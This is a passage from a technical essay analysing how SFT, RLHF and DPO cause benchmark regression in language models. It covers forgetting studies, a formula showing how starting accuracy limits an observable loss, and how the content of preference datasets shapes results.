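Chen's team illustrated the idea with bell curves standing in for a model's old and new behaviour. With a single curve, the SFT-like method forgot slightly less. Its overlap with the old behaviour fell by 0.64, against 0.70 for the RL-like method. With two curves, one for each behaviour, the RL-like method could move the new one and leave the old one nearly intact, while the SFT-like method lost 0.12 of the overlap. The team think a real language model is more like the second case. That seems reasonable, but the toy example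 shows only that such an effect is possible.

Their experiments on real models are better evidence. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most settings. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, had attributed RL's lower forgetting to the way it weights each answer's update. When Chen's team switched to a simpler algorithm without that weighting, the model learned less but still forgot far less than under SFT. The model also forgot little under SFT when they had it write new answers at the start of each epoch and trained it on the correct ones. Using answers written only once, by the initial model, wasn't enough to keep forgetting that low.

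Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached a similar result in *RL's Razor* with a 3B Qwen model trained on maths, science questions and tool use. When they used SFT to train a model on an RL-trained model's answers, it matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. In a small image-classification experiment, SFT on specially chosen labels forgot even less than RL did. They attribute the differences in forgetting to how far each set of answers moves the model from its starting point.

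These findings suggest a more precise version of the trlX claim. The replies in Anthropic's dataset came mostly from its own 52B models, so SFT trained Pythia and GPT-NeoX to imitate a different model. The match between teacher and student seems to matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports training two smaller models on answers from Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT, which is from a different family, regressed on many more tests than Qwen3-14B-Base did. The Qwen model trained with SFT also scored higher than the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

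The choice of learning rate, which was also a weakness in the trlX experiment, is still disputed. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than people think, and notes that some earlier studies used fixed settings or chose the learning rate that gave the best score on the new task. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also finds that low rates help preserve a base model's abilities. Chen's team had tried a rate ten times lower for SFT on the model's own answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same score on the new task, even with more epochs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs from each method, which answers much of the objection for their three tasks.

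The amount of training could reconcile some of these results. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that SFT and RL cause comparable forgetting when the model has adapted only a little to the new task, and that SFT causes more forgetting as training gets stronger. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found the two similar enough in reasoning training to analyse them together. RL can also erode skills that the model learned earlier in the same run. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a model's successful answers from an RL run for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting, which suggests that the shift in RL's training data over time is itself a cause.

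It is uncertain how far this applies to RLHF. Chen's and Shenfeld's teams started from instruction-tuned models and rewarded correct answers, whereas a reward model trained on human preferences may favour answers that are worse for a benchmark. OpenAI's PPO also trained on the model's own answers, yet the 175B model still ended up with large benchmark losses. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, so it may not get the protection of on-policy data. The evidence supports blaming SFT for most of the loss in the trlX pipeline, but not assuming that SFT is to blame in any other pipeline or that the RL stage is safe.

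### The scores a report needs

A report of "no regression" should at least give the scores of the base model, the SFT model and the final model on every test. The SFT score, which is missing from OpenAI's table, must come from the checkpoint where preference training began. All three models need to be tested with the same questions, prompt format, number of solved examples and scoring rule. Reporting both zero-shot and few-shot scores is even better.

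If a report leaves out the base model's score, its claim should cover only preference training. The same limit applies when researchers start from another company's finished model. Xiao's team found no drops after running DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but Meta had already post-trained that model, and any accuracy lost then would not appear in the team's comparison.

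## Check whether the starting accuracy is high enough to show a loss

Suppose a developer reports that a base model scored 27% on a four-option test, then 26% after SFT and 27% after RLHF. Random guessing would score about 25%, so even if training had erased everything the model knew about the subject, its score would have fallen by only about two points. A flat result from such a low start is therefore weak evidence that the model kept its knowledge.

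### How much a score can fall

A simple calculation shows how the starting score limits the loss. It is an illustration, and no real model follows it exactly. Assume that a model either knows the answer to a question or picks an option at random, which is the assumption *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* uses to correct for lucky guesses. Let $a$ be the accuracy before training and $g$ the chance level. If the model knows a share $\kappa$ of the answers, it gets all of those right and a fraction $g$ of the rest:

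$$a = \kappa + (1-\kappa)\,g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \kappa = \frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

Now suppose training makes the model lose a share $f$ of the answers it knew and gain a share $e$ of those it didn't know. Each lost answer costs $1-g$ of a mark on average, because the model will sometimes guess it right anyway. Each gained answer adds $1-g$ for the same reason. These factors cancel, which leaves:

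$$\Delta = e(1-a) - f(a-g)$$

The table uses a four-option test ($g$ = 25%) and a model that loses a tenth of what it knew ($f$ = 10%).

| Starting accuracy | Change if it gains nothing ($e$ = 0) | Change if it gains 5% of unknown answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.5 points | +3.0 points |
| 50% | −2.5 points | 0 |
| 85% | −6.0 points | −5.25 points |

The rate of forgetting is the same in every row, but with no gains, the model that starts at 85% loses twelve times as many points as the one that starts at 30%. With some gains, the lower-scoring model improves its score despite forgetting a tenth of what it knew. Gains and losses cancel at a starting accuracy of $(e+fg)/(e+f)$, which is 50% here and would be 33% on a test where guessing never works.

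*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* points out that a model may start getting questions right because it has become better at expressing knowledge it already had, rather than because it has gained new knowledge.

The same paper limits the share of questions a model can forget to the share it knew at the start, which is $(ka-1)/(k-1)$ for starting accuracy $a$ on questions with $k$ options. On a four-option test, this limit is 6.7% of the questions for a model that starts at 30% accuracy and 80% for one that starts at 85%.

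Real models don't guess evenly, because they can often rule out an option or two, and plausible wrong answers can pull their scores below chance. Pythia 160M, the smallest model in the trlX experiment, scored 17.2% on OpenBookQA before any fine-tuning, while chance on this four-option test is 25%. A bigger weakness of the formula is that it applies the same $f$ and $e$ to every model. If weak models forget a larger share of what they learned, they could lose more points than strong ones.

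### TriviaQA losses in trlX

The trlX scores fit the formula surprisingly well. Havrilla and colleagues applied the same SFT on human-preferred replies to models of four sizes and tested them on TriviaQA, where guesses are almost never correct. The last column shows the formula's scores if every model now misses 88% of the questions it used to get right and gets 1% of the others right.

| Model | Before SFT | After SFT | Change in points | Share of score lost | Formula |
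|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 1.1% | 1.3% | +0.2 | none | 0.0 |
| 1.4B | 4.8% | 1.6% | −3.2 | 67% | −3.3 |
| 6.9B | 15.1% | 2.7% | −12.4 | 82% | −12.4 |
| 20B | 25.9% | 4.1% | −21.8 | 84% | −22.1 |

Models with higher starting scores lose more points, and models of 1.4B parameters or more lose a large proportion of their score. Someone who tested only the 160M model would report no regression, even though the same training cut the two largest models' scores by about four-fifths.

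The pattern is similar on Lambada. Scores fell by 3.3, 11.4, 16.6 and 21.5 points from starting accuracies of 24.8%, 45.8%, 56.4% and 72.0%. With $f$ at 32% and $e$ at 6%, the formula gives drops of 3.4, 11.4, 15.4 and 21.4 points.

I chose the two rates to match the scores, and the formula is just a straight line in $a$, so a good fit shows only that losses grew steadily with starting accuracy. The models with higher starting accuracy were also larger, so the scores can't separate the effects of accuracy and size. A shift to chattier answers could produce the same fit if it made every model lose about the same share of its correct answers.

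SFT caused this damage, not reinforcement learning. But the low scores after SFT also limit what the trlX results can show about PPO. PPO alone lowered the 20B model's TriviaQA score by 3.2 points, or 12%. After SFT, PPO lowered it by only 0.4 points, but that was still 10% of the remaining score. PPO may have been about as harmful in both runs, with a smaller drop in the second because the starting score was much lower. The 0.4-point change could also be sampling error. Lambada doesn't fit this explanation. The SFT model still scored 50.5% there, which was high enough to show a loss, and PPO raised the score to 52.9%.

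### A vision model with a weak and a strong start

The trlX models differ in capacity as well as accuracy, so a comparison at one size is more useful. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2023) provides one using LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. Crowdworkers judged 10,000 pairs of answers, choosing the answer with fewer claims unsupported by the image, or the more helpful one if neither had any unsupported claims. The team trained a reward model on these choices and then ran PPO.

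The experiment used two versions of the 7B model. One was trained only on LLaVA's original SFT data, and the other was also trained on human-written question-answering and captioning data. After RLHF, the first version's accuracy on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, rose from 38.7% to 40.0%, while the second version's fell from 52.1% to 50.8%. Results were similar on POPE, which asks whether an object appears in an image: the first version rose from 76.0 to 78.2 and the second stayed at 82.7.

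This pattern matches the formula's prediction, but the evidence is weak. The MMBench changes were only 1.3 points in each direction, and the weaker version's score wasn't close to what guessing would produce. MMBench asks each question several times with the options in a different order and counts it as correct only if the model is right every time, so guessing scores far below 25%. One of the other models in the comparison scored 6.6%.

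The extra SFT data may also have made the stronger version's score easier to lower. Adding only the A-OKVQA multiple-choice questions, one of the new datasets, raised MMBench accuracy from 38.7% to 48.5%. Much of the higher starting accuracy could therefore have come from recent training on multiple-choice questions, and PPO on open conversations might partly undo that gain.

The reward mattered at least as much as the start. Sun and colleagues trained the stronger 7B version in three ways:

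| Reward for the 7B model | MMBench before | MMBench after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 7B reward model | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| Plain, 13B reward model | 52.1% | 48.9% |
| Fact-augmented, 13B reward model | 52.1% | 51.4% |

In the fact-augmented version, the reward model also received captions of the image or human-written explanations of the answer. The team subtracted reward for long answers and for wrong choices on questions with a known answer. Both versions had the same starting accuracy and the same size of reward model, but the fact-augmented version lost 0.7 points and the plain one lost 3.2.

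The 13B model is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It had the highest starting accuracy, 57.5%, and fact-augmented RLHF raised it to 60.1%. If we set $f$ to about 11% and $e$ to about 9% to match the two plain 7B runs, the formula predicts that the 13B model's accuracy would fall by roughly 2.5 points. The fact-augmented reward can't easily explain the gain, since the 7B model's accuracy fell slightly with the same kind of reward.

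Score changes within MMBench don't follow starting accuracy either. Under fact-augmented RLHF, the 7B model's largest drop was in logical reasoning, its weakest category, from 28.3% to 24.2%. Its largest gain was in its second-weakest category, comparing details across objects, from 35.9% to 40.0%. The 13B model improved in all six categories.

Sun's team expected that RLHF would not harm the general abilities of larger models. Results from two model sizes give little support for that, and the 13B model also received higher-resolution images.

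### Qwen and Llama on school maths

Two models of nearly the same size can also start at very different scores. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied SFT to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using the same set of chats, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. On GSM8K, a school maths test, Qwen fell from 82.22% to 65.50%, while Llama fell only from 57.01% to 54.74%. The final scores don't come from ordinary DPO, which weakens this result as support for the starting-accuracy hypothesis.

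Zhu's team froze the original network and trained one extra layer at the bottom. When the model answers, it computes two sets of scores for the next token, one using the extra layer and one without it. The program then mixes them:

$$\text{scores} = \lambda \times \text{DPO scores} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{SFT scores}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the SFT model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the DPO-trained one. Setting $\lambda = 2$ doubles every change that DPO made to the scores, which roughly imitates training with half the KL penalty. The figures of 65.50% and 54.74% are from $\lambda = 2$.

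| GSM8K accuracy | λ = 0 (SFT) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 (DPO) | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.01% | 60.05% | 60.65% | 57.92% | 54.74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.22% | 77.75% | 72.71% | 68.99% | 65.50% |

At the setting that corresponds to normal training, Llama gained 3.6 points and Qwen lost 9.5. The gap between those changes is slightly smaller than at $\lambda = 2$ (about 13 points against 14), but here only Qwen, which started higher, lost accuracy. On MMLU, the changes were in the same directions but smaller, with Llama rising from 59.78% to 59.91% and Qwen falling from 71.39% to 70.37%. Both models improved on TruthfulQA, where they started within about two points of each other.

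Zhu and colleagues describe the overall effect as a slight decrease in reasoning ability. This understates Qwen's loss and doesn't apply to Llama at $\lambda = 1$.

The formula can reproduce both GSM8K results at $\lambda = 1$ with a single pair of rates, but only if DPO corrects a third of the answers that the SFT models got wrong and makes wrong almost a fifth of those they got right. That seems like a lot of change from general preference data, though counting the individual questions that changed could confirm it. A simpler explanation is that the models differ in other ways. They had different pretraining, and Zhu's team chose the DPO settings that worked best for each one, so DPO may also have changed Qwen more.

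Adding the two DPO runs by Liu and colleagues removes any clear trend. Those also used prompts from UltraFeedback and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Model | GSM8K before DPO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 38.8% | −7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 57.0% | +3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.7% | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 82.2% | −9.5 |

The four runs differ in the answers used for training and in how much of the network DPO could change. Still, the two large losses came from the runs with the lowest and highest starting accuracy.

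### Small models that lost the most

The main objection comes from the results of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, where the small, less accurate models lost a lot of accuracy and the 13B and 52B models gained accuracy or stayed level. If the rates are the same for every model, the formula predicts the reverse, because a higher starting accuracy always means a bigger loss or a smaller gain. The formula could match these results only if larger models lost a smaller share of the answers they had right before RLHF, or corrected a larger share of those they had wrong.

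Many of the small models' scores on four-option tests were probably close to chance, partly because the prompts listed the options in a way that tended to hurt small models. These scores couldn't fall much further, so most of the measured loss probably came from tests where scores had more room to fall, such as Lambada. RLHF may have damaged the small models even more than their average scores show.

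Accuracy is a model's score on one test at one moment. Capacity is how much the model can learn and store, and its number of parameters is a rough guide to this. Larger models usually have more of both, but the two should have opposite effects on regression. Higher accuracy gives a model more to lose, while greater capacity should let it learn new behaviour with less interference.

Another experiment by Bai's team illustrates the benefit of capacity. They trained preference models (another name for reward models) on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, and varied the weight of the harmlessness judgments. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on the helpfulness judgments by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model, but only 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one. These models judged answers instead of writing them, so the result is only indirect evidence about benchmark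 scores after RLHF.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* compares nearly 30 combinations of model and training and finds that larger models forgot less in most kinds of training. It measures forgotten questions as a share of the whole test, corrected for guessing. Larger models generally know more answers at the start, so they forgot less even though they had more to forget. The exception was large-scale reasoning training of models that were already instruction-tuned, where size didn't explain the results.

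Other studies disagree about whether larger models forget more. According to the paper's review of earlier work, Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger pretrained models resisted forgetting better, mostly in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Luo and colleagues found more forgetting as language models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Starting accuracy could help reconcile these findings, since the larger models in Luo's range may have had more correct answers to lose.

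### How securely the model holds an answer

Two models of the same size can have the same accuracy but differ in how likely they are to lose it. Suppose both pick the right option on a question, but one gives it a probability of 90% and the other gives it 31%, with the next option at 29%. A small change in the weights could easily reverse the second model's choice but not the first's. If a weak model gets most of its correct answers by narrow margins, it will have a high $f$, which could offset the effect of having few points to lose.

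Standard accuracy scores hide these margins. A tester can estimate something similar by having the model answer each question many times and recording how often it succeeds. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* does this for logic, maths and coding problems. For each problem it finds the highest success rate at any checkpoint so far, then splits the overall change into two parts:

$$\text{net change} = \text{gain up to the best rate reached} - \text{loss since then}$$

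In one run, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on successful coding answers in the order an RL run had produced them. It gained 41.8 points and lost 12.4, so it finished about 29 points above its start. Its final score alone would not show the loss. When the same answers were shuffled, the loss was only 4.3 points.

The study also reports pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct. Pass@64 was lower with the original order than with the shuffled order in five of six settings. For Qwen2.5-3B on maths, the original order gave 23.2% accuracy on a single attempt and 51.9% pass@64, compared with 26.0% and 59.4% for the shuffled order. The researchers suggest that the model lost more on problems it could solve only rarely.

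Pass@64 magnifies small changes in rare successes, so the larger gap in pass@64 doesn't by itself prove that rare successes are more fragile. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 2% to 1%, its single-attempt score drops by one point, but its chance of success in 64 attempts drops from 73% to 47%. This sensitivity makes pass@64 useful for spotting losses in a model with low accuracy. But the training data here were answers that a program had checked, so we don't know whether human feedback has the same effect on rare successes.

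### The same model at different stages of pretraining

Comparing checkpoints from one model's pretraining separates accuracy from capacity more cleanly, because they all have the same number of parameters but later ones usually score higher. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, using OLMo-1B, an open model with public intermediate checkpoints. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and, separately, on the TULU instruction dataset. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that performed best on the fine-tuning task.

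The base model kept improving on standard tests as it was pretrained on more text. After fine-tuning on the Anthropic dialogues, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on tests such as ARC than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. It also did up to 3% worse than the 2.3 trillion checkpoint on AlpacaEval, which measures the instruction-following that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

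This result goes beyond what the starting-accuracy hypothesis predicts. In the formula, a model that starts with higher accuracy loses more points but still finishes ahead, provided $f$ and $e$ are the same for both models and add up to less than 100%. The longer-trained OLMo checkpoint finished behind, so it must have forgotten a larger share of what it knew or gained less from fine-tuning.

OpenAI's largest model presents a similar problem, since PPO cost it 26% of its few-shot SQuADv2 score and cost the 6B model only 16%.

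Springer's team tested the idea that longer training makes a model more fragile. They trained small models, mainly one with 30 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Higher learning rates did more harm.

The team measured the damage with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Accuracy levels off at a chance score, so weaker models have fewer correct answers to lose. Perplexity doesn't level off this way, so that effect alone can't explain the growing damage. Each small model also finished its own learning-rate schedule, whereas the public OLMo-1B checkpoints came from different points in a single schedule.

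The effect may depend on model size. Springer and colleagues didn't see the decline in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, and they don't know whether it would appear later. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) provides some related evidence from fine-tuning OLMo checkpoints on GSM8K. Longer pretraining could make the result more sensitive to small disturbances during training, but this sensitivity measures stability rather than lost accuracy on other tests.

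None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, which Springer's team left for future work. A direct test could use the public OLMo checkpoints, running the same RLHF procedure from several pretraining checkpoints of one model and comparing the accuracy losses. For now, there is good evidence that low starting accuracy can hide a loss, but much weaker evidence that high starting accuracy causes one under RLHF.

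### Checking a report of no regression

The quickest check is to subtract the chance level from the starting score, which gives roughly the most the score could fall if training erased everything the model knew. The model that started at 27% on a four-option test could lose only two points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 65.7% on MMLU and 75.7% on GSM8K, could lose about 41 and 76 points. A low starting score therefore doesn't explain the stable results that Liu's team found for that model on both tests.

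It also helps to divide any loss by the maximum possible loss, which is the starting accuracy minus chance accuracy. On a four-option test, where chance is 25%, a fall from 30% to 29% removes a fifth of the score above chance, while a fall from 85% to 84% removes less than 2% of it. This ratio is unreliable when the starting accuracy is very close to chance, because a few lucky answers can change it a lot.

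If the starting score is too low, the developer should add an easier test of the same subject. In the trlX results, the 6.9B model fell after SFT from 66.7% to 60.6% on ARC's Easy set, but only from 31.9% to 30.9% on its Challenge set. A developer who published only the Challenge score could have reported almost no change. Including solved examples in the prompt can also help by raising the base model's score.

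The best evidence is a count of the questions that went from right to wrong after RLHF and of those that went from wrong to right. The average can stay the same while many questions change in each direction, and the counts show how much forgetting the gains offset. When a model rarely answers correctly, the developer should sample many answers per question before and after RLHF. This matters most on new, difficult benchmarks, where even a strong model's starting accuracy may be too low to fall much.

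## Check which prompts and answer pairs the preference data contain

Two developers who run the same algorithm on the same checkpoint can get different benchmark results because they chose different preference data. For example, the public dataset Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming problems. Training a Llama model on it with DPO raised the model's score on the coding test HumanEval by 12.8 points but lowered its score on ARC's harder science questions by 9.9 points. DPO on a general-purpose dataset raised both scores.

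The DPO update helps explain this. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, write out its gradient, which moves the weights in this direction:

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\,(g_w-g_l)\big]$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the amount training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the amount it has raised that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$ starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns the pair. $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the weight changes that would make the preferred and rejected answers more likely, respectively, and the update subtracts $g_l$ from $g_w$. Features that both answers share therefore tend to cancel. If both answers solve a maths problem correctly and only the preferred one uses bullet points, the update mostly teaches the model to use bullet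 points, even though the prompt was about maths.

### Five datasets under one training setup

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) applied the same SFT to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, then ran DPO with the same settings on each of five public datasets. They used a language model to sort the prompts by task.

| Dataset | Size | Maths | Coding | Source of the judgments |
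|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | 16.7% | 12.4% | Mixture of public sets, mostly AI |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | 28.9% | 8.5% | Mixture of public sets, mostly AI |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | 3.6% | 13.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 3.3% | 5.2% | Human ratings |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | 0% | 100% | None: the rejected program has bugs inserted on purpose |

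The next table shows the change from the SFT checkpoint in points, with the lowest and highest change for the four general datasets. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, BBH and MuSR test reasoning, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. MATH contains competition problems, and HumanEval+ checks the HumanEval programs more strictly.

| Benchmark | Llama, general datasets | Llama, code only | Qwen, general datasets | Qwen, code only |
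|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.3 to +1.2 | −2.3 | 0.0 to +0.9 | +0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | −0.7 to +0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 to +0.6 | +0.1 |
| GPQA | +0.3 to +1.3 | +1.5 | −0.9 to +0.3 | −0.6 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 to +9.9 | +9.3 | +0.6 to +2.8 | +0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | −0.4 to +3.0 | −9.9 | +0.4 to +1.1 | +0.3 |
| BBH | −0.4 to +3.2 | −2.5 | −0.8 to +0.6 | −0.2 |
| MuSR | −1.3 to +0.5 | −1.7 | −1.0 to +0.3 | −1.9 |
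| HellaSwag | −0.3 to +4.4 | −7.0 | +0.2 to +1.9 | +0.4 |
| WinoGrande | −2.1 to −0.2 | −6.5 | −1.1 to −0.2 | −2.7 |
| IFEval | −0.9 to +7.9 | −2.6 | +2.1 to +10.0 | +3.0 |
| GSM8K | +0.7 to +5.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 to +6.1 | +1.0 |
| MATH | +2.8 to +10.6 | +3.0 | +1.5 to +6.9 | +0.1 |
| HumanEval | +1.2 to +9.3 | +12.8 | +3.4 to +7.8 | +11.9 |
| HumanEval+ | −1.7 to +3.1 | +7.3 | +0.2 to +6.0 | +9.6 |

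The choice among the four general datasets made little difference on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but it changed scores by several points on MATH, IFEval and HumanEval. A developer who tested only the first three benchmarks could report roughly the same result for all four datasets.

Training on the code-only dataset gave both models their best coding scores, but it also gave Llama its worst scores on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Llama's average over the 14 tests hardly moved, from 50.1 to 50.2, so the average alone would suggest no regression.

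Qwen's scores fell much less after training on the same code pairs. Its largest drop was 2.7 points, on WinoGrande, and its ARC score rose slightly. Training on a narrow dataset can lower scores on other subjects, but it doesn't always.

### Whether the prompts exercise the tested skill

If coverage matters, scores should rise on skills that the prompts exercise and may decline on others. The coding results fit this prediction well, but the maths results fit it less closely.

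Llama gained more on MATH with datasets that held more maths examples: 10.6 points with TuluDPO (about 46,000 examples), 8.3 with ORPO (about 13,000), 6.7 with UltraFeedback (about 2,200) and 2.8 with HelpSteer2 (about 350). These counts are estimated from the sizes and shares above. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of maths examples may matter more than their share. (Another table in their paper lists TuluDPO's maths share as only 5.3%, which would still leave it with the most examples.) But on GSM8K, the best dataset for both models was ORPO, which has the largest share of maths examples but not the largest number.

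Dataset size is also a confound. With the other settings fixed, a bigger dataset means more updates to the model, so HelpSteer2's small size may explain why it changed the scores so little. The code-only dataset raised Llama's MATH score by 3.0 points even though it contained no maths. Llama started at only 12.1% on that test, so part of its gain could come from learning to lay out an answer.

Training can weaken a skill that no dataset targets, such as the one WinoGrande tests. WinoGrande scores fell in all ten runs, by between 0.2 and 6.5 points. The runs aren't fully independent, because they share two starting models, and some of the drops are tiny. Still, a developer who left WinoGrande out would have missed the only test on which every dataset lowered the score.

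Preference data can also contain questions from the benchmark itself. UltraFeedback includes some prompts from TruthfulQA, so a higher TruthfulQA score after training on UltraFeedback may partly come from those prompts, unless the developer removed them first. This overlap can't be the only cause of such gains, because the code-only dataset raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points.

Training on preference data can lower a model's benchmark score even when the questions come from the benchmark's own training set. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with DPO on 6,725 questions from the GSM8K training set. Human annotators wrote the preferred answers, and the model generated the rejected ones. Accuracy on the GSM8K test fell from 23.88% to 18.20%, and the trained model tended to repeat itself and write nonsensical calculations full of digits. Digits were more common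 in the human solutions than in the model's, and the model seems to have learned that difference instead of how to solve the problems.

Contrary to the coverage hypothesis, Kim and colleagues expect preference pairs that resemble general-capability data to be riskier, because both kinds of text would change the same parts of the model. To test this, they split human preference pairs into four groups by how much vocabulary each pair shared with general data. The average loss on general benchmarks was 0.95, 1.43, 0.73 and 0.84 points, ordered from the least similar group to the most similar. There is no trend in either direction, so shared vocabulary is probably too crude a measure to settle the question.

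### How difficult the examples are

A dataset can include maths but lack the difficult examples a model needs to practise. If a developer drops those examples, the model will probably score lower on demanding tests such as GSM8K, even if it gets better at chat.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested Selective DPO, a method that does this. They split the preference data in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on the pairs in the other half. After three splits, they ranked every pair by its average loss. A high loss means that a model trained on similar data still has difficulty ranking the right answer higher. Selective DPO then trains on the easiest half of the pairs, in order from easy to hard.

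The team used UltraFeedback and four models that had already gone through SFT. These are the GSM8K scores:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO on all pairs | After DPO on the easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9% | 44.4% | 43.7% |

Every model scored lower with the easiest half of the data than with the full dataset, though the gap for Gemma was under a point. Mistral's drop was by far the largest. With the same change in data, Mistral's length-adjusted win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 27.1% and its MMLU score rose by two points, so the change would have looked like a clear improvement to someone who checked only those two benchmarks.

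Gao and colleagues name two causes for Mistral's low score. The first is the missing hard examples, many of which involve mathematics. The second is answer format. GSM8K's scoring counts only a final number that follows a fixed marker, and Mistral often gave the correct number in a conversational reply that didn't use this format.

When the team kept the easiest 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, Mistral's score recovered to 28.6%, close to the ordinary DPO result but still 12 points below the SFT checkpoint. This may well be evidence that more hard examples help, as the team argues, but the extra pairs could also have changed how the model formats its answers. Rescoring both models' answers with a rule that accepts the number anywhere in the text would separate the two causes.

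Difficulty depends on the model as well as the prompt. In a separate experiment with Qwen-2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep, judged by chat win rate, rose from 64% for the 3B model to 81% for the 14B model. These shares don't measure how much hard data a model needs to keep its maths score. Some of the hardest pairs were also mislabelled, although reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help.

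In Liu's two runs, Mistral trained on other models' answers and lost far more on GSM8K than Llama, which trained on its own. The source of the answers can't fully explain Mistral's losses, because in the ordinary DPO column of Gao's comparison both models trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, and Mistral still lost 10.3 points while Llama gained 4.2. Something about the Mistral checkpoint, or the settings used with it, made its GSM8K score more likely to drop.

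### Whose answers the pairs contain

Many developers prefer on-policy pairs, in which the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* explains that models differ in how they write, so pairs from a related model give more reliable guidance about the answers the trained model is likely to produce. The research on forgetting described earlier also suggests that training a model on its own answers should disturb its existing abilities, and therefore its benchmark scores, less than training it on answers from an unrelated source.

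Huang and Goyal tested several sources with one starting model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and one set of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They built the pairs in three ways:

- **One source:** sample five answers per prompt from a single model, then pair the answer that the reward model ArmoRM scores highest with the one it scores lowest. The source was either LLaMA-2 itself or another model.
- **Two sources, scored:** take one answer from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and let ArmoRM choose the winner.
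- **Two sources, fixed winner:** take one answer from each of two models and always prefer the one from Gemma, the model they treated as stronger.

| Pairs used for DPO | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.28% | 12.57% |
| LLaMA-2's own answers | 21.51% | 22.36% |
| Mistral's answers | 21.76% | 15.49% |
| Gemma's answers | 23.76% | 15.89% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers | 23.91% | 19.59% |
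| Gemma and Mistral, scored | 22.16% | 14.13% |
| Gemma always beats Llama-3 | 19.82% | 14.02% |
| Gemma always beats Mistral | 18.62% | 13.26% |

LLaMA-2's own answers were the best choice for chat, as advocates of on-policy data would expect, but not for preserving the maths score. GSM8K fell by 1.8 points with those answers and rose slightly with answers from Gemma or Llama-3. Differences this small could be chance, but they don't show that training on a model's own answers prevents regression.

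Better answers might explain the result, since Gemma-2 and Llama-3 are stronger models than LLaMA-2 and their preferred answers probably contain better reasoning. If so, training on another model's answers may lower benchmark scores by disrupting more of what the model already does, but a stronger model's answers may also raise scores by teaching it to reason better.

The two fixed-winner datasets led to unusually large losses on GSM8K, of 3.5 and 4.7 points. They also lowered the score on MixEval-Hard, a broader test, from 24.55 to 21.1 and 20.55, while the other pairings left it between 24.3 and 26.5. The scored version used exactly the same Gemma and Mistral answers and lost only 1.1 points on GSM8K, so mixing two sources didn't cause the damage.

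### How the two answers differ

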